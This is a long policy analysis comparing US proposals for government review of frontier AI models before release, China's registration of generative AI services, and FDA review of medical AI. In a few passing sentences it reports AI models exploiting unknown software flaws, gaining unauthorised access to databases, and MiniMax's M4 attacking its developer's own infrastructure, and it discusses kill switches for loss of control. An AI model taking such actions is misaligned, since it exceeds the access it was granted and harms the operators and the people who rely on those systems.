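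A third Senate effort would give the government a veto. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), relaying a Reuters report, describes a draft under negotiation among John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators were still arguing about who would run the tests and how much power the government would have. They had published no text by mid-September, so it was not publicly known what would happen if the reviewers ran late. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before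 the election.

### Emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on July 23. Under the bill, private assessors would continuously watch the largest developers, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model in an emergency, but developers would not need approval before releasing a model.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The Commerce Department could raise that number but not lower it, which would be a problem if developers learn to reach the same capability with less computing. Duties increase with the developer's size, and the bill requires an assessor only for companies that, over three years, had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

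The assessor, called an independent verification organisation, would judge whether, given the company's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would report at least every six months and cover models the company uses only internally as well as those it sells. It could not stop anything itself, but if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

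These assessors face conflicting incentives. An assessor can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate protection, and the bill lists no comparable penalty for being too strict. But the developer chooses and pays its assessor, and could presumably replace a strict one with a more lenient one when a contract ends.

The emergency power has fairly strict limits. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days unless it is renewed on a new finding. The company can request a quick hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then challenge it in the federal courts in Washington.

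A single provisional order could have covered the Fable 5 suspension, but Commerce would have had to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting the order. It would also have had to show a present or impending risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's main defence in June was that weaker models on sale could produce the same outputs. The bill's exemption for publicly available information would probably not have helped, because it covers only information from sources "other than a foundation model". Anthropic might have had a stronger argument under another part of the definition, which requires that the model's help with a weapon is not publicly available.

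This power would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That seems to bar them from using export controls as they did in June, though they could still try to describe a future directive as being about foreign access.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House on the same day, responds to incidents that have already happened. It came a week after the Hugging Face break-in became public. Developers of the most powerful models would have to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down those models. The homeland security secretary could order developers to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

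TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists the triggers as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. These numbers are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but the deaths or damage must already have occurred. The bill covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a model above a compute threshold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. The government's cybersecurity agency would write the detailed rules on which companies, models and incidents count. Companies that ignore a shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A working off switch would be useful under any of these proposals, since an order to stop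 only works if the company can carry it out.

### An industry-funded body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed on July 14 that the laboratories pay for a standards body of their own under federal supervision. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Under Demis Hassabis's proposal, laboratories would at first voluntarily share models with the review body up to 30 days before release, so that it could test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Formal rules "could quickly follow" once the tests had proved effective, Hassabis wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The body would use its own benchmarks to determine which models count as frontier. Its board would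 include independent experts and people from the open-source community, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*.

Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that the Treasury Secretary had helped develop. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* considers a FINRA-style body a reasonable choice but argues that the institutional form "was never the hard part". That seems right, since a body with this structure could have a veto or only an advisory role, and could hold a model back or allow its release when a deadline passed.

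| Proposal | Who would act | Which models | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner bill | NSA tests | Strong at tasks that pose serious risks | From 21 days before release |
| Senate draft | Government could block | Most advanced capabilities | Before release, details unsettled |
| Hassabis plan | Industry-funded body tests | Set by the body's benchmarks | Up to 30 days before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary could suspend | More than $10^{26}$ training operations | At any time, for 45 or 90 days |
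| Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary could shut down | Revenue and compute thresholds | After a serious incident |

### When the reviewer runs out of time

OpenAI and Anthropic published rival plans in June. OpenAI's would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself how to proceed. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

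*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, argues that OpenAI's "mandatory" evaluation is closer to advisory, because an evaluator that cannot refuse permission works as a well-funded team of testers attached to a disclosure rule. Khan accepts that publicity and legal liability may be enough for most risks, but they are weakest for catastrophes, which a later lawsuit cannot undo.

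A published warning from CAISI might have more effect than this suggests, since a request alone was enough to delay GPT-5.6. But a company that complies because it fears the current administration may stop complying under the next one.

The deadline is the more serious weakness. In a hypothetical example, the laboratories submit 20 models a year at random times. Each review occupies a team of six specialists for four weeks, and the law allows exactly four weeks. An agency with 12 specialists can run two reviews at once, or 26 a year, so it looks adequately staffed. However, it cannot finish on time if a model arrives while both teams are busy. Telephone engineers use a formula for the same problem, the chance that a caller finds every line engaged:

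$$B = \frac{a^c/c!}{\sum_{k=0}^{c} a^k/k!}$$

Here *c* is the number of teams and *a* is the average number of reviews that would be under way if a team were always free, which is 20 × 4/52, or about 1.5. The last column of the table shows the alternative default rule, under which a model must wait for its review.

| Specialists | Models a year released without a finished review | Average extra delay if models must wait |
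|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | Backlog grows without limit |
| 12 | 6 | About 3 weeks |
| 18 | 3 | About 3 days |
| 24 | 1 | Less than a day |

With 12 specialists, almost a third of the models go without a full review, even though the agency has spare capacity over the year. With 24, the choice of default rule hardly matters. Real submissions would probably bunch together more than random ones, because laboratories hurry to respond to each other's launches. A developer worried about its model could also deliberately submit it in a busy month. Advance notice of release dates and permission to borrow staff would help the agency.

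OpenAI's plan partly addresses the problem by making evaluation compulsory only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. This safeguard would work better in the first year than in later ones, when experts may have left for industry. Khan suggests either tying the agency's funding to the number of evaluations or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. She also questions the need for a new industry of private assessors. There are roughly five frontier laboratories, so government staff could do the work, which would also avoid having companies pay their own examiners.

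The House sponsors' June draft implied funding of about $100 million a year, and Khan expects that hiring experts would be the main strain on that budget. The FRONTIER Act dropped the funding. The bill assigns its duties to a new Commerce under secretary but provides no budget, no special hiring powers and no section setting up the office, according to the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The only fees in the bill's transparency provisions cover the cost of registering developers.

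Understaffing at the office, like a missed deadline, could delay the largest developers' duty to hire an assessor. The duty begins a year after the office licenses the first assessor with room to take them on, so it would never begin if the office licensed no one. Even if the office wrote its licensing rules within the required 180 days and issued a licence that same day, the assessor might not start work until about 18 months after enactment.

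### Constitutional and administrative limits

US courts are particularly suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that make people get official permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a film censor must decide within a short, fixed time. To keep a film off the screen, the censor must also go promptly to court and bear the burden of proof there.

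Whether releasing an AI model counts as speech is disputed. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that export licensing of encryption source code was a prior restraint, but the court withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place. Model weights are harder to describe as speech than source code, because programmers do not read them to exchange ideas. A model's answers are easier to describe as speech, and a test of whether a model will explain how to make a pathogen examines the content of those answers.

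The Supreme Court applies a less strict standard to permit rules that don't depend on the content of speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it upheld a permit requirement for large events in parks because officials had adequate standards to follow and courts could review their decisions. A regulator could therefore more easily defend tests of what a model can do, such as breaking into a computer, than tests of what it will say.

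If *Freedman* applied in full, the FRONTIER Act's short orders and burden of proof would help it survive, but requiring the company to ask for the hearing would count against it. A rule that made developers wait indefinitely would be the most likely to be struck down. Khan's time-limited extension is easier to defend, and it still avoids granting permission just because an office is short of staff.

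Administrative law also makes a permanent review body slow to start. The FRONTIER Act requires the usual public notice and comment for its regulations. Under Executive Order 12866, agencies should normally allow 60 days for comment, and the White House budget office may spend up to 90 days reviewing a significant rule before the agency proposes it and up to 90 more before the agency finalizes it. Together these steps could take 240 days, well over the 180 the Act allows, not counting the time needed to write the rules. Reviews often take less than the maximum, but Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had not settled what counts as a reportable incident.

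The Paperwork Reduction Act requires separate approval for the government's own forms. An agency that wants to ask ten or more companies the same questions must normally invite comments for 60 days and then wait up to 60 more for the budget office to decide. The regulations treat any rule of general applicability as reaching ten companies, even if it covers only a handful of laboratories. If the budget office misses its deadline, the agency may infer approval, which is the same default that OpenAI wants for AI models.

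An industry-funded body would also probably need a new law to make binding rules for AI. Fortune notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory power to delegate to self-regulatory organisations, and its remit is securities markets. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private AI body might likewise need a federal agency to confirm any ban before it took effect.

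### California's law without an approval step

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier AI developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, and all frontier AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers do not need the state's approval to release a model.

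*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with many contributors, explains that governments may lock in useless rules if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is therefore meant to produce evidence in the meantime, by trusting companies to design their own precautions and letting officials check their claims.

The law's first year provides only limited evidence that this approach works. Lawmakers in New York and Illinois quickly adopted similar frameworks. The Carnegie report also describes previously hypothetical risks that were documented during the year, such as models that exploited unknown software flaws or gained unauthorised access to databases. But the law did not necessarily bring these to light. The public learned of the July break-in at Hugging Face from the victim. The state's first summary of incident reports is not due until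 2027, and the Carnegie report does not count how many companies complied.

The report finds that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Two contributors have since moved to the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, and one to the emergency services office, so the report is well informed but not entirely detached.

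Requiring approval at release would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in either, so SB 53's record so far is poor evidence for or against licensing.

The federal bills could also override state AI laws. The June House draft proposed doing so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and its sponsors name SB 53 as a target. Khan warns of a gap if Congress overrides working state laws before the federal replacement can function. The FRONTIER Act would give large developers a year to publish their federal safety frameworks.

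### The case against approval before release

Critics of pre-approval make a good argument that dangerous capabilities are hard to measure. Khan points out that evaluators have no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI systems' progress at improving themselves, and that even tests for cyber and biological capabilities lack common methods. Without reliable tests, a regulator with a veto would have to guess, and might refuse safe models or approve dangerous ones and give buyers false confidence. This is a reason to limit any veto to capabilities that evaluators can demonstrate, such as a working attack on a protected system. It is a weaker reason to have no veto, because officials forced to act without a procedure would also be guessing, as they may have done in June.

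OpenAI objects to concentrating the decision in one office. Its plan calls for many sources of expertise instead of "a single institutional gatekeeper". OpenAI also worries that reviews would discourage companies from releasing models in small steps and learning from each one. Khan calls the concern about a single gatekeeper legitimate, but notes that OpenAI's solution removes the only hard stop. Whether reviews would discourage small releases depends on which updates need a new review. Exempting small changes would preserve most of the benefit of gradual release, but several exempt updates could add up to a dangerous change.

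Approval can also protect large companies from competition. Khan argues that compulsory evaluations and audits impose a cost on start-ups as they reach the frontier, and that the effect depends on where the threshold is set and who pays. The FRONTIER Act spares smaller firms the cost of a permanent assessor, but a company with $4 billion in revenue would also have no assessor, even if its model were very dangerous. A public fund for evaluations would avoid this trade-off by letting Congress base the threshold on capability alone.

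## China's registration requirement for generative AI services

China has run a compulsory review of generative AI services for more than three years, whereas the US Congress is still debating whether officials should approve AI models before release. The Chinese review covers ordinary chatbots and image generators as well as the most powerful systems, and about 1,245 services had passed it by the end of October 2026.

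Article 17 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 15, 2023, applies to public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means nearly every public chatbot. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Companies' internal tools, non-public research and services abroad are not covered, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*.

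### Algorithm filing and service registration

Algorithm filing is the older procedure. Rules of March 2022 for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video, required providers to file within 10 working days of starting a service, so the filing is a notification about a product already in use. Article 17 refers to those rules, so as written it seems to require little more of a chatbot's provider than paperwork and a self-assessment.

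In practice, regulators added a second procedure for generative services, registration, which is much harder than algorithm filing. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an account by the pseudonymous Bit Wise based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024, describes algorithm filing as largely a formality. Registering a generative service involves officials testing the model, often more than once, before the public can use it. One lawyer explained that regulators had put the procedure into practice first and that formal law might follow.

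Scholars have disagreed about whether registration works like licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many firms merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators treat registration more like licensing, because they withhold acceptance until a model satisfies them. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan. Providers have to wait until officials accept their registration, and Article 17 sets no deadline for a decision, so the CAC has approval power even though the text describes a filing.

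### An application from start to finish

A company that has trained its own chatbot and wants to open it to the Chinese public normally begins with algorithm filing. This takes up to 40 working days, according to *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?*, a guide from AppInChina, which sells help with Chinese market entry. The company then assesses its chatbot against a technical standard and sends the results to the provincial cyberspace office, along with its user agreement, data labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions.

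The first version of the standard was TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national committee for cybersecurity standards. A national standard replaced it on November 1, 2025: the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The main thresholds are the same in both:

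| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random sample | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% clean |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% clean |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions by hand, 1,000 by software | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
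| Questions it should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The company writes the questions itself. It needs at least 2,000 for the test of answers, covering 31 listed risks, and must update them monthly. A chatbot that avoids politics altogether can't pass, because the questions it should answer (last row of the table) have to include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs".

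Next, the company gives provincial officials a test account. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether each province runs its own tests or only forwards documents to the national CAC, and some said outside agencies do the testing. Officials have not published the questions they ask. If they dislike the model's behaviour, the company retrains it and tries again.

Once the CAC accepts a service, the provincial office announces it, and the CAC periodically compiles a national list. Beijing's office announced one new service in July 2026, bringing the city's total to 257 (Qianlong, *北京市新增1款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务*, 2026). Applications built on a registered model must display the model's name and registration number.

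A developer that only connects its product to a registered model registers with the local office and skips the national review, according to Digital Policy Alert. The 2024 standard required anyone building on another company's foundation model to choose a registered one. The 2025 standard drops that clause, but the easier registration still gives small developers a good reason to choose a registered model, which brings customers to the companies that own those models.

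### What the counts show

Cui (2025) gives the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) counts for 2023 and 2024. The counts for 2025 come from MLex (2025) and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest figures are in the CAC's notice for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| Date | Services registered nationally | Applications registered locally |
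|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | |
| August 2024 | 188 | |
| December 2024 | 302 | |
| June 2025 | 439 | 233 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted about 37 services a month in 2025 and 66 a month in September and October 2026. In 2024, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling with the number of filings and might reserve the full review for high-risk models. That August, the CAC's director promised to streamline the process and cut companies' costs. The higher rate could reflect quicker reviews, more staff or more applications.

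ChinaTalk puts the usual wait at two to five months, with wide variation. A compliance vendor's guide, Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System* (2026), estimates three to six months. If ChinaTalk's range still holds at the current rate of 66 registrations a month, about 130 to 330 applications that will eventually succeed are pending at any time.

The CAC does not publish refusals. A lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust its model and apply again, though some may repeat this process for a long time. The Chinese news outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of 305 Chinese models had registered, but this is weak evidence about refusals, because research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to launch them. The numbers of applications, withdrawals, repeat rounds and officials doing the work are unknown.

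Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the cost of compliance. The sampling looks affordable. A text-only service needs people to judge at least 4,000 pieces of training data and 1,600 answers, which would take one person less than five weeks at an assumed two minutes each. Filtering the training data, retraining the model and waiting for registration probably cost far more. The wait would be hardest for a start-up with no other income.

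### What the tests cover

Three quarters of the questions that the standard allocates to particular risks concern either discrimination or content that violates "core socialist values". The latter includes subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism, pornography and false information. The remaining risks include copyright and privacy infringement, and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. Zou and Zhang likewise describe the Measures as aimed particularly at the safety of information content.

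The 31 risks do not include help with weapons or cyberattacks, or a model escaping human control. A request for help with a bomb might count as promoting terrorism, or fall under the catch-all for content that other laws prohibit. Even then, the pass mark would be a poor safeguard, because a company can devote as few as 20 of its 2,000 questions to some of the risks, and its model could fail all 20 and still score well above 90%. Averaging is reasonable when one bad answer does limited damage, but much less so when an answer could help someone make a pathogen.

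The 2024 standard did have a general clause on such dangers, which told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, replicate itself or modify itself, and to watch for AI being used to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The clause set no test or threshold. The 2025 standard omits it but adds checks for backdoors (hidden behaviours that someone can trigger in a model) and rules for models that run on phones.

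Most of the detailed changes in 2026 dealt with other harms. Measures on humanlike AI services, in force since July 15, require providers to monitor users' emotional dependence and intervene in cases of addiction, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a state-led safety benchmark announced in July addresses data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

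Outside the registration standard, officials have shown more interest in severe risks. A draft revision of the general rules for internet services would strengthen the response to larger AI safety risks (Yicai, *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见*, 2026). A new version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework appeared in September and covers AI agents and open-source models (Mills, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, 2026). Earlier versions were guidance. In November, officials were preparing standards that would cover AI from development to deployment and address loss of control, but the news reports summarised in *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (AiSeek, 2026) gave no timetable.

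A World Internet Conference report, written largely by Chinese institutions, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. The published registration standard includes neither such tests nor such thresholds. The CAC's own tests are secret and might include something similar, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected them to prioritize content.

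The start-up MiniMax's restriction of its M4 model is the clearest recent example of a Chinese developer holding back dangerous capabilities, and it was the company's own decision. In December 2026 MiniMax reported that M4 could break published cryptographic schemes and attack the company's own infrastructure. It restricted some capabilities in the public version and planned to offer them separately to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. DeepSeek had just announced stricter conditions for releasing its most advanced models. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, describes both companies' measures as company policies. Officials may have encouraged these measures privately, but registration does not appear to have required them.

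### Whether registration slowed Chinese developers

The requirement probably delayed some early launches. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on August 31, about two weeks after the Measures took effect. Baidu may have spent some of those five months improving the product, so the regulatory delay could have been shorter.

DeepSeek released its V3 model on December 26, 2024, and its reasoning model R1 25 days later, on January 20, 2025, although registration usually takes at least two months. This was possible because the list records services, and V3 and R1 share a single DeepSeek entry, as ChinaTalk points out. Developers update their models constantly, but only one service on the national list changed its registered details in September and October 2026. The 2025 standard calls for companies to reassess important updates themselves.

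This arrangement takes established developers very little time, but it can let a large increase in capability go unreviewed. A company that registered a weak chatbot in 2024 may now be running a far stronger model under the same entry.

Publishing a model's weights may not require the review at all, because the standard applies to services that generate content for the public, and a downloadable file does not obviously fit that description. Chinese developers have not fallen behind in open models. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* reports that DeepSeek's models matched leading Western ones in early 2025. By December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, though they were some months behind the strongest closed American ones. US export controls on chips could account for much of that gap, so it is weak evidence that registration holds developers back.

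Foreign companies may have a harder time. Apple launched Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024 but got approval in China only in July 2026, with Baidu and Alibaba as reported partners, according to *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026). Apple also had to find local partners at a time of trade tension, so it is unclear how much of the 21 months the review took.

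Bit Wise suggests that because products for the public face stricter requirements, some companies may prefer to sell to businesses, or to launch abroad while they wait. Either would leave Chinese consumers with fewer services.

### A workable gate and a veto over speech

The Chinese system is good evidence that a government can require checks on public chatbots without stopping a competitive industry. Officials can also enforce the requirement after launch. The CAC may take down unregistered services, and app stores must verify compliance before listing a product, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The large number of registered providers suggests that the fixed costs have not restricted the market to a few very large companies.

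China's registration process is weaker evidence that a government could review frontier models for catastrophic risk at the same pace. Reviewers need only patience and a list of forbidden topics to ask a chatbot 1,000 questions, but they need scarce specialists to find out whether it can break into a protected network. Bit Wise describes the Chinese procedure as a potential tool for governing frontier risks later. Officials already have access to the models and the power to delay their release, but they would need different tests and probably a new review for each major model.

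A critic would say that the registration requirement works well because its purpose is censorship. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, writes that the Chinese government can veto which AI products its citizens use and what content those products produce. Loesel, who works at the James Madison Institute and opposes requiring government approval for models in the United States, argues that a light registration rule grew into a licensing regime and that an American review could do the same.

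China's experience supports the warning that officials will turn notification into approval, since a filing that providers made after launch became a permission they needed before it. It offers less support for the prediction that a narrow test of hacking ability will expand into a test of opinions, because the 2023 Measures required generated content to reflect core socialist values from the start.

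The CAC can refuse to register a model, but its use of this power is hard to measure because it does not disclose how often it sends models back for political answers and how often for leaking personal data. Researchers could estimate how much content control a company adds for the Chinese public by putting the same questions to the downloadable version of its model and to the registered service built on it. This comparison would not show how much of that control officials demanded.

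## Premarket review of medical AI by the US Food and Drug Administration

The FDA has reviewed AI products for far longer than China's internet regulator has. It reviews software intended to diagnose or treat disease, and the oldest AI device on its public list dates from 1995. The list had 1,614 entries in September 2026, none of which used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The true total is probably higher, because the FDA finds these devices mainly by searching their public summaries for AI-related terms, as IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) explains.

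### Three routes to the market

A company's route depends on how risky its device is and whether something similar is already on sale.

Most AI devices get 510(k) clearance. The company compares its device with one already legally on the market, and the FDA decides whether the two are "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and test performance. The company does not have to run a prospective study, meaning one planned in advance and then carried out on new patients. As of July 2025, 1,195 of the 1,247 listed AI devices had taken this route, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*.

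A device of low or moderate risk with no older equivalent needs a De Novo classification. If the FDA grants one, it creates a new device type with its own rules, and later products can use the first device as their comparison in a 510(k). High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the company to produce clinical evidence that its own device is safe and effective.

| Route | Devices of all kinds authorised in 2025 | Standard fee | Small-business fee | Average days to a decision |
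|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 3,238 | $28,653 | $7,163 | 139 |
| De Novo | 27 | $191,020 | $47,755 | 248 |
| Premarket approval | 41 | $636,732 | $159,183 | 316 |

The counts come from Emergo by UL, a consultancy, and include devices without AI. The fees, from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page, apply from October 2026 to September 2027. The waits are for applications submitted in the year to September 2024. The 510(k) average comes from the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, and the other two come from its *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026). The premarket approval figure leaves out the few applications that went to an outside advisory panel.

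Waits have probably grown since then. MedTech Dive (2026), citing the investment bank BTIG, reports that 510(k) clearances took an average of 156 days and premarket approvals an average of 599 days in the first half of 2026. A few outliers raised the average for premarket approvals, which covers only 23 devices.

The FDA can meet its deadlines while companies wait much longer. It aims to decide 95% of 510(k) applications within 90 days, and it met that deadline for 99% of the 2024 applications. But the clock stops whenever the FDA asks a company for more information, so the average total wait was still 139 days, against a target of 124. If the FDA misses a deadline, the company must still wait for a decision.

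The chance of success also differs a lot between routes. The FDA cleared 411 of the 455 radiology 510(k)s it accepted for review from the 2024 group and refused 11. The other 33 ended when the company withdrew or the FDA deleted the application. The FDA granted 29 of 72 De Novo requests and declined 18, and the other 25 ended without a ruling.

### Two devices from submission to decision

Harrison.ai, an Australian company, sells Annalise Enterprise, software that checks medical scans for urgent findings and alerts a radiologist. According to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database, the agency received an application for the software on November 28, 2025, and cleared it on March 3, 2026.

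The review took 95 days. The FDA's radiology office decided every 510(k) it completed from that fiscal year's applications within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for companies to respond, so it almost certainly spent at least five days waiting for this company to supply something. The FDA does not normally publish such requests, so outsiders can see that it cleared the device but not what the review changed.

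A De Novo summary can give more detail about the evidence. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for eye damage caused by diabetes, and it was the first device the FDA authorised to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image. Its maker applied on January 12, 2018, and the FDA granted the request 89 days later, on April 11. The FDA's public summary describes a prospective study of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Among the 819 people whose results the company could fully analyse, IDx-DR detected 87.4% of cases of more than mild disease and correctly gave a negative result to 89.5% of people without it.

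The decision also set rules for any later device of the same type, including a requirement for clinical performance data. When a competitor, Eyenuk, got 510(k) clearance for its retinal software in 2020, it could compare the software with an older device but still had to test it on patients. A 510(k) can therefore be demanding if the FDA set strict requirements for the first device of its type.

### Approving updates in advance

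Medical device law is based on the assumption that the product on sale will stay much the same as the one the FDA examined. If a company makes a significant change, it generally has to apply again. This approach works better for a hip implant than for software that its maker can improve by retraining it on new scans.

A company that retrained its software every three months and needed a new 510(k) for each version would pay $114,612 a year in standard fees. With reviews averaging 156 days, the next version would be ready before the FDA had cleared the last one, so hospitals would always be using an outdated version. The company might also stop fixing small problems because each fix would cost too much.

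A predetermined change control plan lets a company make planned changes to an AI device without applying to the FDA again, provided the FDA has authorised the plan. The company submits the plan with its original application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results each must achieve. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) traces the idea to a 2019 FDA proposal. Congress wrote it into law in 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025.

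Under a hypothetical plan, the maker of software that detects lung nodules could retrain it with added scans from new hospitals, provided the new version missed no more nodules than the old one on a fixed set of test scans. The maker could not use the plan to make the software detect heart disease, because that would be a new intended use.

The plan gives companies less freedom than Chinese registration, under which a developer can replace a chatbot's model with a much stronger one and keep the same entry. But the plan leaves the company to judge its own test results when an update is due. If a fixed test set stops resembling the patients hospitals see, an update could pass the test and still perform worse in use.

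### Which software escapes review

Many health programs do not have to go through any of the three review routes. Congress has excluded software for hospital administration, patient records and healthy living, along with some decision-support tools that let a clinician independently check the basis for a recommendation.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on two of these exclusions. Under the 2022 guidance, decision-support software that gave a clinician one specific recommendation generally counted as a device. The FDA now does not intend to enforce its requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The revised wellness guidance also allows some wearables to estimate measures such as blood pressure without review, if their makers do not offer them for diagnosing or managing disease. The Congressional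 Research Service calls the approach "somewhat deregulatory".

A threshold change like this could help researchers measure what review achieves, as the change in merger notification did. However, exempt products do not appear on the FDA's list, so researchers would need another way to find them and their failures.

In October 2025 Harrison.ai's representatives petitioned the FDA to exempt certain radiology software for detection, diagnosis and triage from 510(k) review under some conditions. The exemption would have let companies decide for themselves how to manage the risks. Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the idea. The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026, four weeks after clearing Annalise Enterprise.

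Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA, in its reply, looked at every 510(k) it had cleared over several years for one category of computer-aided detection or diagnosis software. It had put all of them on hold before clearing them, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing or its results. Many of the companies already had similar software authorised.

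This is good evidence that review makes companies produce more evidence than they otherwise would. It is weaker evidence that review prevents harm, because a product with poorly documented tests may still work. If even experienced companies always fall short, the FDA may be explaining its requirements badly. The agency chose which category to cite, so companies may fall short less often in others.

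The FDA also rejected the argument that radiologists would notice a device's mistakes. In breast screening, a doctor often cannot tell without a biopsy whether the software has correctly flagged a cancer. This makes it harder to rely on monitoring after release, because many errors would go unrecorded.

An earlier attempt at exemption also failed. In January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the health department proposed exempting broad classes of AI and computer-aided detection software from review. Radiology groups objected, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, and the Biden administration withdrew the proposal in April 2021.

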